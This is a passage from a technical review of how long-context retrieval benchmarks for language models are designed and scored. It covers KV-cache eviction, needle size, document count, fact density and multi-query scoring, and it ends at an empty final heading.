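Llama scores 91.3 on the templated biographies and 45.9 on the long LLM-written passages. The two datasets differ in nearly everything, so the gap doesn't establish that natural prose is much harder to search.

| | Knowledge manipulation | Long context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | templated | LLM-written |
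| Length | 32 words | about 1,100 words |
| Evidence | mostly one short sentence | may be spread across the passage |
| A sample reference answer | Cora | The riverine fossil station of Thaloris |
| Llama 3 8B, F1 | 91.3 | 45.9 |

Other scores in the suite are evidence against the text source being the main cause. Llama scores 80.3 on the multi entity set, which is also LLM-written, so its scores on two LLM-written sets differ by 34 points. It also scores higher on multi entity than on the templated coreference passages.

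Length alone is an unlikely explanation too. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B scored 99.3% on RULER's retrieval tasks at about 8,000 tokens, several times the length of the passages on which it scores 38.7 here. RULER's queries repeat the needle's key word, which makes retrieval easier, but a model that can search 8,000 tokens that well should be able to search 1,100 words.

The questions and the scoring rule are better candidates. The prompt tells the model to answer briefly and return only the answer, yet many reference answers in the LLM-written sets are long phrases. One question in the long context set asks where Kaelin Vireo was from. If tokens are counted as words, the reply "Thaloris" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/6, for an F1 of 0.29. In the hops set, one reference answer is "A sacred city built by the Itzaca, aligned with celestial cycles". A model that answered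 "an ancient city in Mexico", which also fits the passage, would get an F1 of 0.13. Counting Llama's tokens instead would change the exact numbers, but brief answers would still be penalized. This penalty hardly arises in the knowledge manipulation set, where answers are names, dates and places.

Llama's results on the multi presence set fit this explanation. It scored 68.0 when given the subject and asked for a fact, and 91.3 when given a fact and asked for the subject. The passages were the same, so their length and style can't explain the difference. A subject is usually a short name, such as "Thunderfang Predator". A fact can be a phrase such as "To improve television and radio broadcasting disrupted by urban development", the reference answer for why a fictional tower was built. In the multi entity set, the sample answers are names in both directions, and the two scores are less than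 a point apart.

The 23-point gap may also exist because a passage mentions its subject repeatedly, which makes the subject easy to find and guess. The samples therefore make it likely that free-form answers lower F1 on the LLM-written sets, but they can't show by how much. Rescoring the existing replies with a rule that accepts a correct short answer would measure the effect without new model runs.

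To measure the effect of the prose, a designer would have to produce the same biographies from templates and with an LLM, at the same length, and ask the same questions about each version.

### Evicting up to 90% of the entries

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues then removed between 10% and 90% of the cache using two eviction rules. One removes the lowest-scoring tokens within each stretch of text, and the other ranks entries across all heads. The models always chose the most likely token, which rules out errors from random sampling.

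Comparing a dataset with itself at different levels of compression avoids the problem of the previous comparison. The passages, questions, reference answers and scoring rule all stay the same, so a fall in the score must come from the eviction, provided the software also stays the same. When Luo and colleagues switched Qwen2.5 7B to a mathematically equivalent attention routine, its score with the full cache fell from 0.897 to 0.611, because tiny rounding differences changed some early tokens and the replies diverged from there.

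On the templated biographies, both models kept an F1 above 90 until about 40% of the entries were removed. Across the suite, performance usually broke down when between 70% and 90% were removed, and larger models tolerated no more compression than smaller ones. Scores on the hops set fell faster than scores on direct questions. *Semantic Integrity Matters* describes a similar pattern in other tests, where retrieval stayed robust under compression but performance on tasks that need a chain of reasoning got much worse.

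The rate of hallucination, meaning invented answers, rose sharply in all five models near 90%. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues call this a "safety cliff" and compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing. The rise is clear, but the data don't establish a phase transition, because the experiments stop at 90% and can't show whether the curve jumps there or keeps getting steeper. The scores of Qwen2.5 3B and 14B on the multi entity set were exceptions, falling in nearly a straight line.

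The same percentage also leaves very different amounts of text. A templated biography and its instructions probably total about 70 tokens, so evicting 90% leaves an average of seven per head. From these, the model would have to answer 13 questions that together cover almost every word of the biography. Evicting 90% of a 1,100-word passage still leaves around 150 tokens per head. Two datasets can therefore differ in what 90% eviction removes as well as in their starting scores, so comparing how fast their scores decline has the same problem as comparing the scores themselves.

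### The Global Eviction Ratio

To explain the rise in hallucination, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues looked at whether the words of the answer were still in the cache. A token is globally evicted if no head has kept its entry. The Global Eviction Ratio, or GER, is the share of the answer's tokens that are globally evicted:

GER(*α*) = (1 / |*T*|) Σₜ *E*(*t*, *α*)

*T* is the set of tokens in the answer, and *α* is the share of the cache that the system removed. *E*(*t*, *α*) is 1 if every head has lost token *t*, and 0 otherwise.

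Suppose that the answer is the date 12 May 1961, which makes three tokens, and that the model has four heads:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | *E* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| May | kept | – | – | kept | 0 |
| 1961 | – | – | kept | – | 0 |

Nine of the 12 entries are gone, but only one token has disappeared from every head, so the GER is 1/3. If head 3 also drops "1961", the GER doubles to 2/3, although the cache has lost only one more entry.

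In this way, removing cache entries gradually could cause a sudden drop in correct answers. If each of *H* heads drops a token independently with probability *α*, the chance that all of them drop it is *α*^*H*. With eight heads, that chance is 0.4% when half of the cache is removed, 17% when 80% is removed and 43% when 90% is removed.

The formula doesn't specify whether the heads are those of one layer or of the whole model, which affects how to interpret the GER. Llama 3 8B has eight key-value heads per layer and 256 in all. If the GER is computed one layer at a time, chance alone would produce a steep rise near 90%. If it is computed over all 256 heads, chance would almost never remove a token from all of them (about two times in a trillion at 90%), so a high GER would mean that the heads tend to discard the same tokens.

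The GER and the hallucination rate rose together, and Ananthanarayanan and colleagues treat the loss of the answer tokens as the main cause of the hallucinations. But both increase with compression, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A better test would hold the compression level fixed and compare questions whose answer tokens survived with questions whose answer tokens didn't.

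### Erasure, and survival without use

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues distinguish two ways compression can fail. In erasure, the answer tokens are gone from every head. In what they call rigidity, some heads still have the tokens but the model doesn't use them. They relate this to how many heads focus on the same token. For each layer, they count the different tokens that receive some head's strongest attention and divide by the number of heads. With eight heads, the result is 1/8 if they all focus on one token and 1 if each focuses on a different token. When many heads depend on one token and the system evicts it, they all have to redirect their attention at once and may miss the answer.

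Some models did fail when the GER was low, so erasure of the answer can't explain every failure. Rigidity is only one of several possible explanations. The GER counts only the answer's tokens, so it would be zero if a cache kept "Porto" but lost most of the needle, including the words that connect Porto with Henrike Doval's work. The model may also have lost its instructions. In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026), eviction methods that didn't protect the start and end of the prompt reached an F1 of at most 0.038, compared with 0.315 for the full cache.

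A high GER doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. The system evicts tokens only after the model has read the whole passage, so tokens after the answer may already contain some of its content. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues assume this is rare.

In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) sorted questions by whether the evidence had survived compression. They used MuSiQue questions that combine two facts, and marked the piece of text that states each fact, typically about three tokens long. They then deleted the evicted tokens from the passage and gave what was left to Qwen2.5 7B as an ordinary prompt. The model gave confident wrong answers to 232 of the 366 questions for which a necessary piece was mostly gone. For example, it named Kevin Smith as the founder of a film company after the real founder's name, Mike Medavoy, was deleted. This is good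 evidence that erasure leads to invented answers, since the model should have abstained.

They also found that the model could fail to use evidence that survived compression. With 80% of the tokens kept and the evidence intact, it answered about half of the questions correctly when it read the surviving tokens as text, but only 1.4% when it worked from a compressed cache. Missing evidence can't explain that gap. The near-total failure probably has a cause specific to their experiment, though. In *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*, Shi (2026) kept only 20% or 30% of the cache with several methods, and every one scored within a point of the full cache on RULER.

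### Rare facts in a lot of filler

The passages in the seven-dataset suite consist mostly of facts that a question might ask about. In a needle test, almost none of the text matters, and an eviction method has to guess which few tokens do. How well it guesses depends heavily on the filler. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives SnapKV's results on three single-needle tasks from RULER, for the model Qwen3-4B and contexts of 8,000 tokens, in percent:

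| Needle and haystack | Full cache | Half evicted | 75% evicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number, repeated stock sentences | 100 | 85.2 | 70.2 |
| Number, essays | 100 | 89.0 | 22.2 |
| UUID, essays | 100 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

Only the haystack differs between the top two rows. The choice of filler makes little difference with the full cache or half of it, but with a quarter of the cache the model finds the needle three times as often among the stock sentences. The bottom row instead changes the value to a UUID. The model must reproduce all 32 digits, so losing a few crucial tokens is enough to make the answer wrong.

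Shi's experiments, from October 2026, help explain why the filler matters. They examine a popular kind of question-agnostic compression in which the model reads the text a second time and the system keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention. Shi kept 5% of the cache. On seven of RULER's eight needle tasks, this included between 5.7% and 7.1% of the answer's entries, hardly more than a random choice would keep. On the eighth, where the haystack consists of stock sentences, it included 50.1%. A model can predict a sentence it has seen hundreds of times without looking back at it, so on the second reading its attention goes to the needle. It can't predict an essay in the same way, so its attention spreads over all of the text.

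Five percent of the cache was enough to hold the answers. When Shi chose which entries to keep by having the model read the question and its correct answer, Qwen3-8B scored 93.5, compared with 94.7 for the full cache. A real system doesn't have the questions in advance, so Shi's method, Attic, has the model write six likely questions and answer them with quotations from the text. The model then rereads these questions and answers, along with the tokens that stand out most from the rest of the text, and the system keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention during this rereading. The table compares Attic with two other methods on Qwen3-8B, each keeping 5% of the cache. LongBench is a set of tasks that mostly use real documents.

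| Method | RULER, 4K | LongBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 96.5 | 47.1 |
| Attic | 82.1 | 40.6 |
| KVzip+ (rereads everything) | 58.6 | 28.6 |
| Expected Attention | 9.2 | 36.5 |

Expected Attention, which Ananthanarayanan and colleagues used for all their experiments, preserves 77% of the full score on LongBench but only 10% on RULER. A likely reason is that real documents often give a model several ways to reach an answer, or let it write a passable summary from whatever remains after compression, while a needle appears only once. KVzip+ scores far higher than Expected Attention on one benchmark and lower on the other, so a tester who used only RULER would rank the two methods in the opposite order from one who used only LongBench.

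Attic's lead over KVzip+ on RULER shrinks from 41.9 points when the system keeps 3% of the cache to 23.5 at 5% and 1.1 at 10%. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues never kept less than 10%, so their results don't cover the range where Shi found the largest gaps.

Wesch and colleagues also found that a selective method helps most when the useful facts are rare. Their method has the model reread only the tokens whose attention keys differ most from the average. With 2% of the cache and contexts of 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 81.5 on the RULER task of looking up several keys together and 90.6 on the task of finding several values for one key. With KVzip, which has the model reread everything, it scored 0 on both.

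Neither approach works well when the haystack is all distractors. If a context contains hundreds of RULER's magic-number sentences, no sentence stands out, and six guessed questions are unlikely to include the right one. On the two RULER tasks of this kind, Attic kept about 5% of the answer's entries, the same as chance. The templated biographies in the seven-dataset suite pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Nearly every word could be the answer to one of the 13 questions, so a system that compresses the text before seeing the question has no filler to discard.

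## Varying passage length, context length and the number of passages

The passages in the compression suite range from 32 to 1,100 words, but each context holds only one of them. When a context holds many passages, a "longer" test can have more text around the answer, a longer context, or more passages. These quantities are tied together. If all passages are the same size, then

context length = number of passages × passage length

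so a designer who chooses two of them has also chosen the third.

| Context length (tokens) | Passage length (tokens) | Number of passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128,000 | 100 | 1,280 |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 128 |
| 12,800 | 100 | 128 |

Any two rows of this table differ in two columns. For example, the passages in the middle row are ten times as long as those in the top row, but there are also a tenth as many competitors.

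At a fixed context length, longer passages leave room for fewer people, which can raise scores a great deal. Suppose that the people in a context share 100 first names, as in LongBioBench, and that a weak model uses only the first name in the query and picks at random among the people who have it. It will pick the right person about 8% of the time among 1,280 people and 57% of the time among 128. The longer passages raise its score sevenfold, although the model is no better at searching.

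Adding filler lets a designer vary passage length, context length and the number of passages more independently. For example, a context of 128,000 tokens can hold 128 passages of 100 tokens if essays fill the other 115,200 tokens, though the needle may then stand out from the surrounding text. A designer can also lengthen only the passage that contains the answer.

### A larger needle in the same haystack

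Needle tests usually vary the length of the context. Dai, Pechi and colleagues (2024) found this too narrow, and their benchmark, DENIAHL, also varies the type, size and pattern of the data. Bianchi and colleagues concentrated on the size of the needle. For each question they made three needles, each of which contains the smaller ones:

| Question set | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
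| CARDBiomedBench (biomedical research) | the answer | and the database query that finds it | and the rows that the query returns |
| NaturalQuestions (questions typed into Google) | the sentence with the answer | its whole paragraph | and the four paragraphs on either side |
| NuminaMath1.5 (mathematics problems) | the final answer | and a textbook solution | and a model's full reasoning |

They tested seven models at temperature 0, placing each needle at several positions among about 20,000 tokens of distractors. The distractors were the same for all three needle sizes. The table gives percent accuracy on the biomedical questions. The scores with distractors are averages over all positions.

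| Model | Small needle alone | Small needle, with distractors | Large needle, with distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 77 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98 | 74 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 48 | 73 |

All three models answered almost perfectly when they saw only the small needle, so it contains everything they need. The distractors cause the errors, and their effect depends on where the needle is. Gemini scored 94% with the small needle at the start of the context and 33% with it near the end. With the large needle, it scored lower at the start (84%) but higher near the end (65%).

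The larger needles differ from the small ones in more than length. In the sample biomedical question, which asks for the location of a genetic variant, the small needle states the location once and the large one states it three times. The variant's name, which a model could use to find the needle, appears once in the small needle and four times in the large one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effects of repetition and literal overlap with the question.

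NaturalQuestions comes closer to a test of size alone, because neighbouring paragraphs are less likely to repeat the answer. In the sample question, about who performed at a Super Bowl, the extra paragraphs discuss what the singers were eating. Needle size made less difference on this set than on the other two, as one would expect if repetition of the answer accounts for part of the effect of needle size. Bianchi and colleagues offer another explanation, that these questions are easier and that models can answer some of them without the needle.

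They also point out that a larger needle takes up a larger share of the context. In another experiment with Gemini and the mathematics problems, they increased the distractors from about 25,000 tokens to 75,000, and the gap between small and large needles persisted. This doesn't settle whether size or share matters, because a needle 50 times as long as another also has roughly 50 times the share, however large the haystack. A designer could equalize the shares by putting the large needle in a proportionally longer context, but then context length would differ.

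### Fewer documents in the same number of tokens

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor et al., 2025) varies the number of documents while keeping the context length constant. It uses MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. Each of the dataset's 2,417 answerable questions comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four contain the necessary facts and the rest are search results on related topics.

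Levy and colleagues reduced the 20 paragraphs to 15, to 10, to 8 and to only the two to four supporting ones. Each time, they extended the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages until the context was as long as before. They kept the supporting facts at about the same positions.

The tests covered a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2. For most models, token F1 was 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents. The number of documents made little difference to Qwen2, which did slightly better with eight or ten than with any other number. The effect was also weaker in the small versions, perhaps because some of them had low scores to begin with. With only the original supporting paragraphs in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the 70B version.

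No model scored above 0.05 without documents, so Levy and colleagues conclude that memorised answers did not affect the comparison. These scores are far below the 26% that Gu and colleagues cite for Llama 3.3 70B on MuSiQue, but the models and probably the prompts were different.

Removing a document in this design also changes the distractor text and lengthens the supporting paragraphs. The removed paragraph is a search result chosen for its resemblance to the question, and it is replaced with text that comes before or after the remaining paragraphs. This new text may well be a weaker distractor. If three of 20 documents are left, each becomes nearly seven times as long on average, by the same method that Bianchi and colleagues used to enlarge their NaturalQuestions needles. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to larger needles.

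A second experiment suggests that adding documents isn't harmful in itself. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the large models did better with more documents. This would make sense if distractors are more confusing when they closely resemble the question. Random paragraphs are probably less confusing than additional text about the same subject as the evidence, and search results are probably more confusing. An experiment that held this resemblance constant would show whether the number of documents still has an effect.

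### Counting many short texts

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) varied the number of items in a prompt and their length. Their tasks require a model to process every item and combine the results, for example by counting the positive film reviews or the paragraphs in English. They used only items that all the models could handle one at a time, so the difficulty had to come from handling many together.

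Sixteen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted eight such tasks with between 2 and 2,000 items. Success rates declined slowly at first and dropped noticeably above 200 items. No model succeeded more than 40% of the time with 1,000 items, or more than 20% with 2,000.

To test whether length caused the decline, Chen and colleagues added RULER's stock sentences about green grass and blue sky to every item, which raised the average item from 136 tokens to 326. Success rates hardly changed when the number of items stayed the same. A prompt with 100 padded items is about as long as one with 240 plain items, so if length alone caused the decline, the padding should have lowered success rates noticeably.

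Chen and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, on a scale from −1 to 1. To widen the range of lengths, they added prompts made of the longest and the shortest items in each dataset. Success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation between length and success was between −0.05 and 0.12, and never statistically significant.

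This is good evidence that the number of items matters in counting tasks, but weaker evidence that length doesn't matter. The padding was very easy to ignore because it repeated the same few sentences between markers that labelled it irrelevant. To save money, Chen and colleagues also left the most expensive models out of the padding experiment. The correlations appear to combine tasks with very different items, from arithmetic problems of about five words to news articles of 371. Models did worst on arithmetic, and these low scores on short items could have hidden a real drop in performance as length increased. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports such a drop even when models find the right information.

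The result may not apply to retrieval either. A counting task requires a correct decision about every item, so small error rates add up. If a model classifies each item correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get every item right 82% of the time when there are 200 items and 14% of the time when there are 2,000. Some errors cancel out in a count, but the decline would still be steep. A model looking for Henrike Doval's hobby needs only one passage and can ignore the others as long as it doesn't mistake one of them for the right one.

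*Needle Threading* (2024) tested retrieval by having models look up between 1 and 25 keys in a long list of keys and values. Context length affected accuracy far more than the number of keys requested. But longer lists also contain more competitors, the keys that the model must not confuse with the right ones, so this result does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, who found the number of competitors more important than context length.

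The number of passages also grows with context length when a system selects parts of a context for the model to read. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a context into chunks averaging 140 tokens, so a context of 128,000 tokens becomes about 914 chunks. The method ranks the chunks using the model's own internal representations and gives the model only the highest-ranked ones. On NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 1.0% when it read the whole context and 24.8% when it read only the selected chunks.

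Accuracy rose at first as the method passed on more chunks, because the needle was more likely to be among them. It then fell, which Kinderman and colleagues attribute to distractors. But each additional chunk also adds 140 tokens, so the longer text could have contributed. They could test this by replacing the lowest-ranked selected chunks with unrelated text of the same length.

### Fact density

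Code can lengthen a templated passage by adding sentences with or without new facts. A language model can instead elaborate on the facts already in the passage, as it did with Doval's early mornings in the workshop and her nights by the river. These methods affect fact density, the number of recorded facts per 100 words, differently. The templated passage about Doval has four facts in 30 words. The table compares three ways to make it about twice as long.

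| Passage | Recorded facts | Facts per 100 words | Side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original templated passage | 4 | 13 | – |
| Four more template sentences | 8 | 13 | more values to confuse with the answer |
| Filler sentences | 4 | 7 | repetitive or unrelated text |
| Elaboration by a language model | 4 | 7 | possible clues and unrecorded facts |

Adding facts keeps the density constant but makes it harder to choose the right value within the passage. If the new facts include the city where Doval went to university, a model that has found her passage has one more city to confuse with her birthplace. Adding filler avoids this, but filler can also affect a model's answers. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that adding a sequence of numbers after a mathematics problem improved the answers of models that had to reply immediately. A tester should therefore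 put filler before the query, and in the same place in every version of the test.

Added detail can make a question easier or harder. If the writer mentions the river, the rod and the late nights, a model has several chances to recognise that Doval fishes, much as the larger biomedical needles repeat the answer. Mentioning two years in Ghent, however, adds a distractor. The record lists neither addition, so the tester can't use it to tell which questions have become easier. A longer passage may also put more text between a person's name and the fact in the query, as the LLM-written passage about Doval does.

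Fact density also changes how many facts the whole context contains. A context of 100,000 words contains 13,000 recorded facts at 13 per 100 words and 7,000 at seven per 100 words. Two contexts of the same length can therefore contain very different numbers of facts that compete with the answer.

No count of facts is available for the compression suite's seven datasets, but the number of questions per 100 words gives a rough idea of how dense the facts are. The templated biographies have 13 questions for 32 words, or 41 per 100 words. The base task has about three per 100 words, and the long context set has 0.9. Some questions cover the same fact in both directions, so the density of facts is lower than these figures. Even so, the templated biographies have about 45 times as many questions per word as the long passages, which is too large a difference to ignore when comparing their scores.

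### Matching length across the two kinds of passage

A fair comparison of templated and LLM-written passages requires the same facts in the same amount of text. One way to achieve this is to start with a larger record. Eight facts about Doval fill about 60 words of template sentences, and a language model can write them as 60 words of prose if the prompt sets that limit. A program can reject any passage that is more than, say, 5% too long or too short and request a replacement. The limit leaves little room for elaboration, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of wording, pronouns and order.

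If the effect of elaboration also matters, the model can write a second, 120-word version from the same eight facts. The matching templated passage has the same eight sentences plus 60 words of filler, which should be varied and about ordinary things unrelated to the questions. Any difference between these longer passages includes the effects of both the added details and the wording.

Every version should also have the same number of passages, with the same people in the same order. Needle depth should match too. If the hobby comes last in the prose and third in the template, the needle's depth differs slightly between versions, which matters little in a context of 1,000 passages but may matter in a context of five.

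Passages with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, because tokenizers differ in how they divide rare names, long numbers and text in other languages. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, most of the prompts that were too long for the model came from the language-identification task, because text in languages other than English usually takes more tokens.

Tokenizers can split an invented name into different numbers of tokens, which is a particular problem for templated passages because they repeat the names. LongBioBench's standard biographies use the full name in all six sentences, so names appear 7,494 times in a context of 1,249 biographies. If one tokenizer uses one more token per name than another, the context is about 7,500 tokens, or 6%, longer. In the pronoun version, which gives each name once, the increase is only 1%. Two versions that are equally long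 for one model may therefore differ in length for another.

Some tests measure context length in words instead of tokens, including LV-Eval, a set of question-answering tasks that Kinderman and colleagues use alongside NoLiMa. LV-Eval's longest contexts have 256,000 words, or about 340,000 tokens at a typical rate of four tokens for every three English words. NoLiMa's lengths are in tokens, so "128K" means a different amount of text in each test.

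The right unit of length depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models, a tester should give them identical text and report how many tokens each one receives. To measure how a model's performance changes as its context window fills up, the tester should count tokens with that model's tokenizer and leave room for the instructions and the reply.

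## Varying the number of queries

The compression suite supplies between 6 and 16 questions for each passage, which a tester can ask in separate prompts or together in one. Asking ten questions in separate prompts, each containing the whole context, repeats the same task ten times and gives the tester a larger sample. A joint prompt, as in RULER's multi-query task, is harder because the model has to find ten facts and write ten answers in one reply. Since "ten queries per passage" can mean either format, a test's description has to specify which one it uses.

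One reason to ask several questions in the same prompt is to reduce cost. Asking a thousand questions in separate prompts, each with 128,000 tokens of context, takes 128 million input tokens. Putting ten questions in each prompt cuts that to 12.8 million. Separate prompts become much cheaper if the tester can store the context's key-value cache and reuse it for every question.

### All-or-nothing scoring

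A joint prompt, like LongBioBench's questions about several facts, can make a model look worse even if it finds each fact as reliably as before. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten answers right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Accuracy per question | 2 questions | 4 questions | 10 questions | 25 questions |
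| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 11% | 0.4% |

Errors often cluster in the same prompts, which makes the calculation inaccurate. With 95% accuracy per question, the share of prompts with all ten answers right can range from 50%, if no prompt has more than one error, to 95%, if the model fails all ten questions in one prompt out of 20 and none in the rest. Chen and colleagues found that models differed widely in how their errors clustered when they had to give an answer for every item before the total. Grok 4 Fast got at least one item wrong in 22% of its runs, with an average of 117 wrong items in each of those runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash got at least one wrong in 13% of its runs, with an average of 5.5 wrong items in each.

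To find out whether the questions interfere with each other, a tester can ask the same ten questions about the same contexts, both in separate prompts and together in one prompt, and score every answer separately. If accuracy per question is 95% in both cases, there is no sign of interference, whatever the all-or-nothing score. If it falls from 95% to 88% in the joint prompt, asking the questions together has lowered accuracy by seven percentage points.

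Separate scores also help show what went wrong. Accuracy that falls towards the end of the list suggests that the model loses track as its reply gets longer. A model that gives Porto as Henrike Doval's birthplace and Leeds as her work city has found both values but swapped them. A third version of the prompt, like the question-aware one in the compression suite, could list all ten questions but ask for only one answer, which would separate the effect of reading the list from the effect of answering it.

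### Looking up 25 keys at once

The most detailed results on joint prompts come from *Needle Threading*, which asked 2024 models for up to 25 values at once. Its keys and values are random identifiers. The scores below are percentages, and the last column gives averages over all numbers of keys.

| Model | Context length | One key | 1 to 25 keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 128K | 100.0 | 99.8 |
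| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 128K | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 128K | 90.9 | 97.3 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 128K | 100.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32K | 89.1 | 51.8 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 32K | 100.0 | 35.0 |

The stronger models' scores barely fell as the number of keys increased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with more keys, but its one-key score comes from only 55 prompts, so each error lowers that score by 1.8 points. The number of keys would probably have to be far above 25 to affect newer models' scores.

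The scores appear to give credit for each correct value, so all-or-nothing scoring probably doesn't explain the large drops in the weaker models. GPT-4o's 99.8% seems to be an average over 90 prompts, and a single failure would have lowered it to 98.9% if a prompt counted only when every value was right. Some low scores may still have little to do with retrieval. Llama 3.1 405B scored 16.7% in contexts of 1,200 tokens and 98.6% in contexts of 10,000. A model that can search the longer list can surely search the shorter one, so the low score more likely comes from a problem with how it formatted its replies.

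Models were much worse at returning many values when the prompt didn't list the keys. In one task, they had to return the value of every key that contained an asterisk. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 82.3%, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.1%, compared with 93.8% when the prompt listed the keys. A list specifies how many answers to give and which key to look for next. Without one, the model has to check every key in the context and determine when it has found all the matches.

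The good results with random identifiers may not carry over to prose. *Needle Threading* also had models follow several chains in which each value is the key to the next pair, all at once. With chains of three steps in contexts of 20,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 25 chains as accurately as a few. But when the chains linked invented events inserted into Edward Gibbon's history of Rome, models did much worse at following several at once.

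### Four questions for a small model

Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, found a steep decline with far fewer questions. They were designing a system in which a large cloud model delegates the reading of long documents to a small model on the user's computer, and they tested how complicated the instructions to the small model could be. GPT-4o wrote questions with one to four parts about excerpts from financial documents, and Llama 3.2 3B answered them. Its accuracy fell from 70% on one-part questions to 15% on four-part questions.

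The paper doesn't state whether partly correct answers earned credit, but the four scores equal whole numbers out of 128 (90, 51, 25 and 19), as all-or-nothing scoring of 128 questions would produce. If scoring was all-or-nothing, it accounts for much of the decline. The table compares the observed scores with those the model would get if it answered each part as accurately as a single question. The last column gives the accuracy per part that would produce the observed score if errors are independent.

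| Parts | Observed score | Expected without interference | Implied accuracy per part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 49% | 63% |
| 3 | 20% | 35% | 58% |
| 4 | 15% | 24% | 62% |

The implied accuracy per part falls by 7 to 12 points, while the score falls by 55 points. The smaller drop is uncertain because, with 128 questions, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The parts of a longer question may also have been harder than the single questions.

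For a user who needs all four answers, splitting the parts into separate requests would improve performance by about nine points, because four separate requests would all succeed about 24% of the time. Narayan and colleagues conclude that splitting improves performance by 56 points, which overstates the benefit for this user.

### Multi-query associative recall

A more basic reason some models struggle with many facts is that their memory has a fixed size. Researchers study this with multi-query associative recall, which *Zoology* (2023) introduced. The model reads a sequence of keys and values and must produce the matching value when a key reappears. If the sequence starts with K 4 P 9 T 1 and then repeats P, T and K, the right outputs are 9, 1 and 4. The pairs are random, like RULER's, but RULER tests language models that are already trained. Researchers usually train small models on multi-query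 associative recall to compare architectures.

An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a separate cache entry for every token, so its memory grows with the text. It can look up P without disturbing what it has stored about K. In *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025), a two-layer transformer solves the task perfectly.

Linear attention saves memory by adding everything into one table of numbers, *S*, which stays the same size however long the text is:

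*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

Here *k* and *v* are the lists of numbers that the model computes for a key and its value. To look up a query *q*, the model calculates

output = *S*ᵀ*q* = Σᵢ (*q*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

If the product *q*·*k*ᵢ is 1 for the matching key and 0 for every other, the output is exactly the right value. But if each key is a list of *d* numbers, at most *d* keys can avoid overlapping, so some must overlap once the model has stored more than *d* pairs. If the product for K and P is 0.6, a query for K returns K's value plus 0.6 times P's, and with hundreds of pairs these extra terms can outweigh the right value.

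*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured how many pairs such a memory can hold. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the table, so a table of 1,024 numbers held about 32 pairs. Changing the number of parameters with the table size fixed made little difference. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as expected if the pairs gradually interfere with each other.

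Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, proved a similar rule for a simplified version of Mamba, another architecture with a fixed-size memory. The memory needed for reliable recall grows in proportion to

number of facts × log(vocabulary size)

and they also proved that no design can do better than this rate. The logarithm is there because identifying one token out of *V* takes log₂ *V* bits. Doubling the number of facts therefore doubles the memory needed, while doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit per fact.

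How much of this memory is used depends on the number of facts, not the number of queries. A model that doesn't know which key will come up has to store every pair, even for a single query. If the queries came before the pairs, it could store only the pairs it needed, as a compression method can when it knows the question in advance. The position of the queries matters for a similar reason. The standard version of the task tends to repeat a key soon after its first appearance, according to *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models*. When the queries could fall anywhere, Mamba failed with only eight pairs.

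A language model with a fixed-size memory may also fail even when its memory has enough room. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer on contexts of 4,096 pairs, and it retrieved 3,442 of them. Its table was as large as those in their language models. Ordinary training on web text doesn't reliably teach this skill, perhaps because so little of the text requires it. In their sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same context. Retrieval improved when they repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a longer context.

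### Answers that fail together

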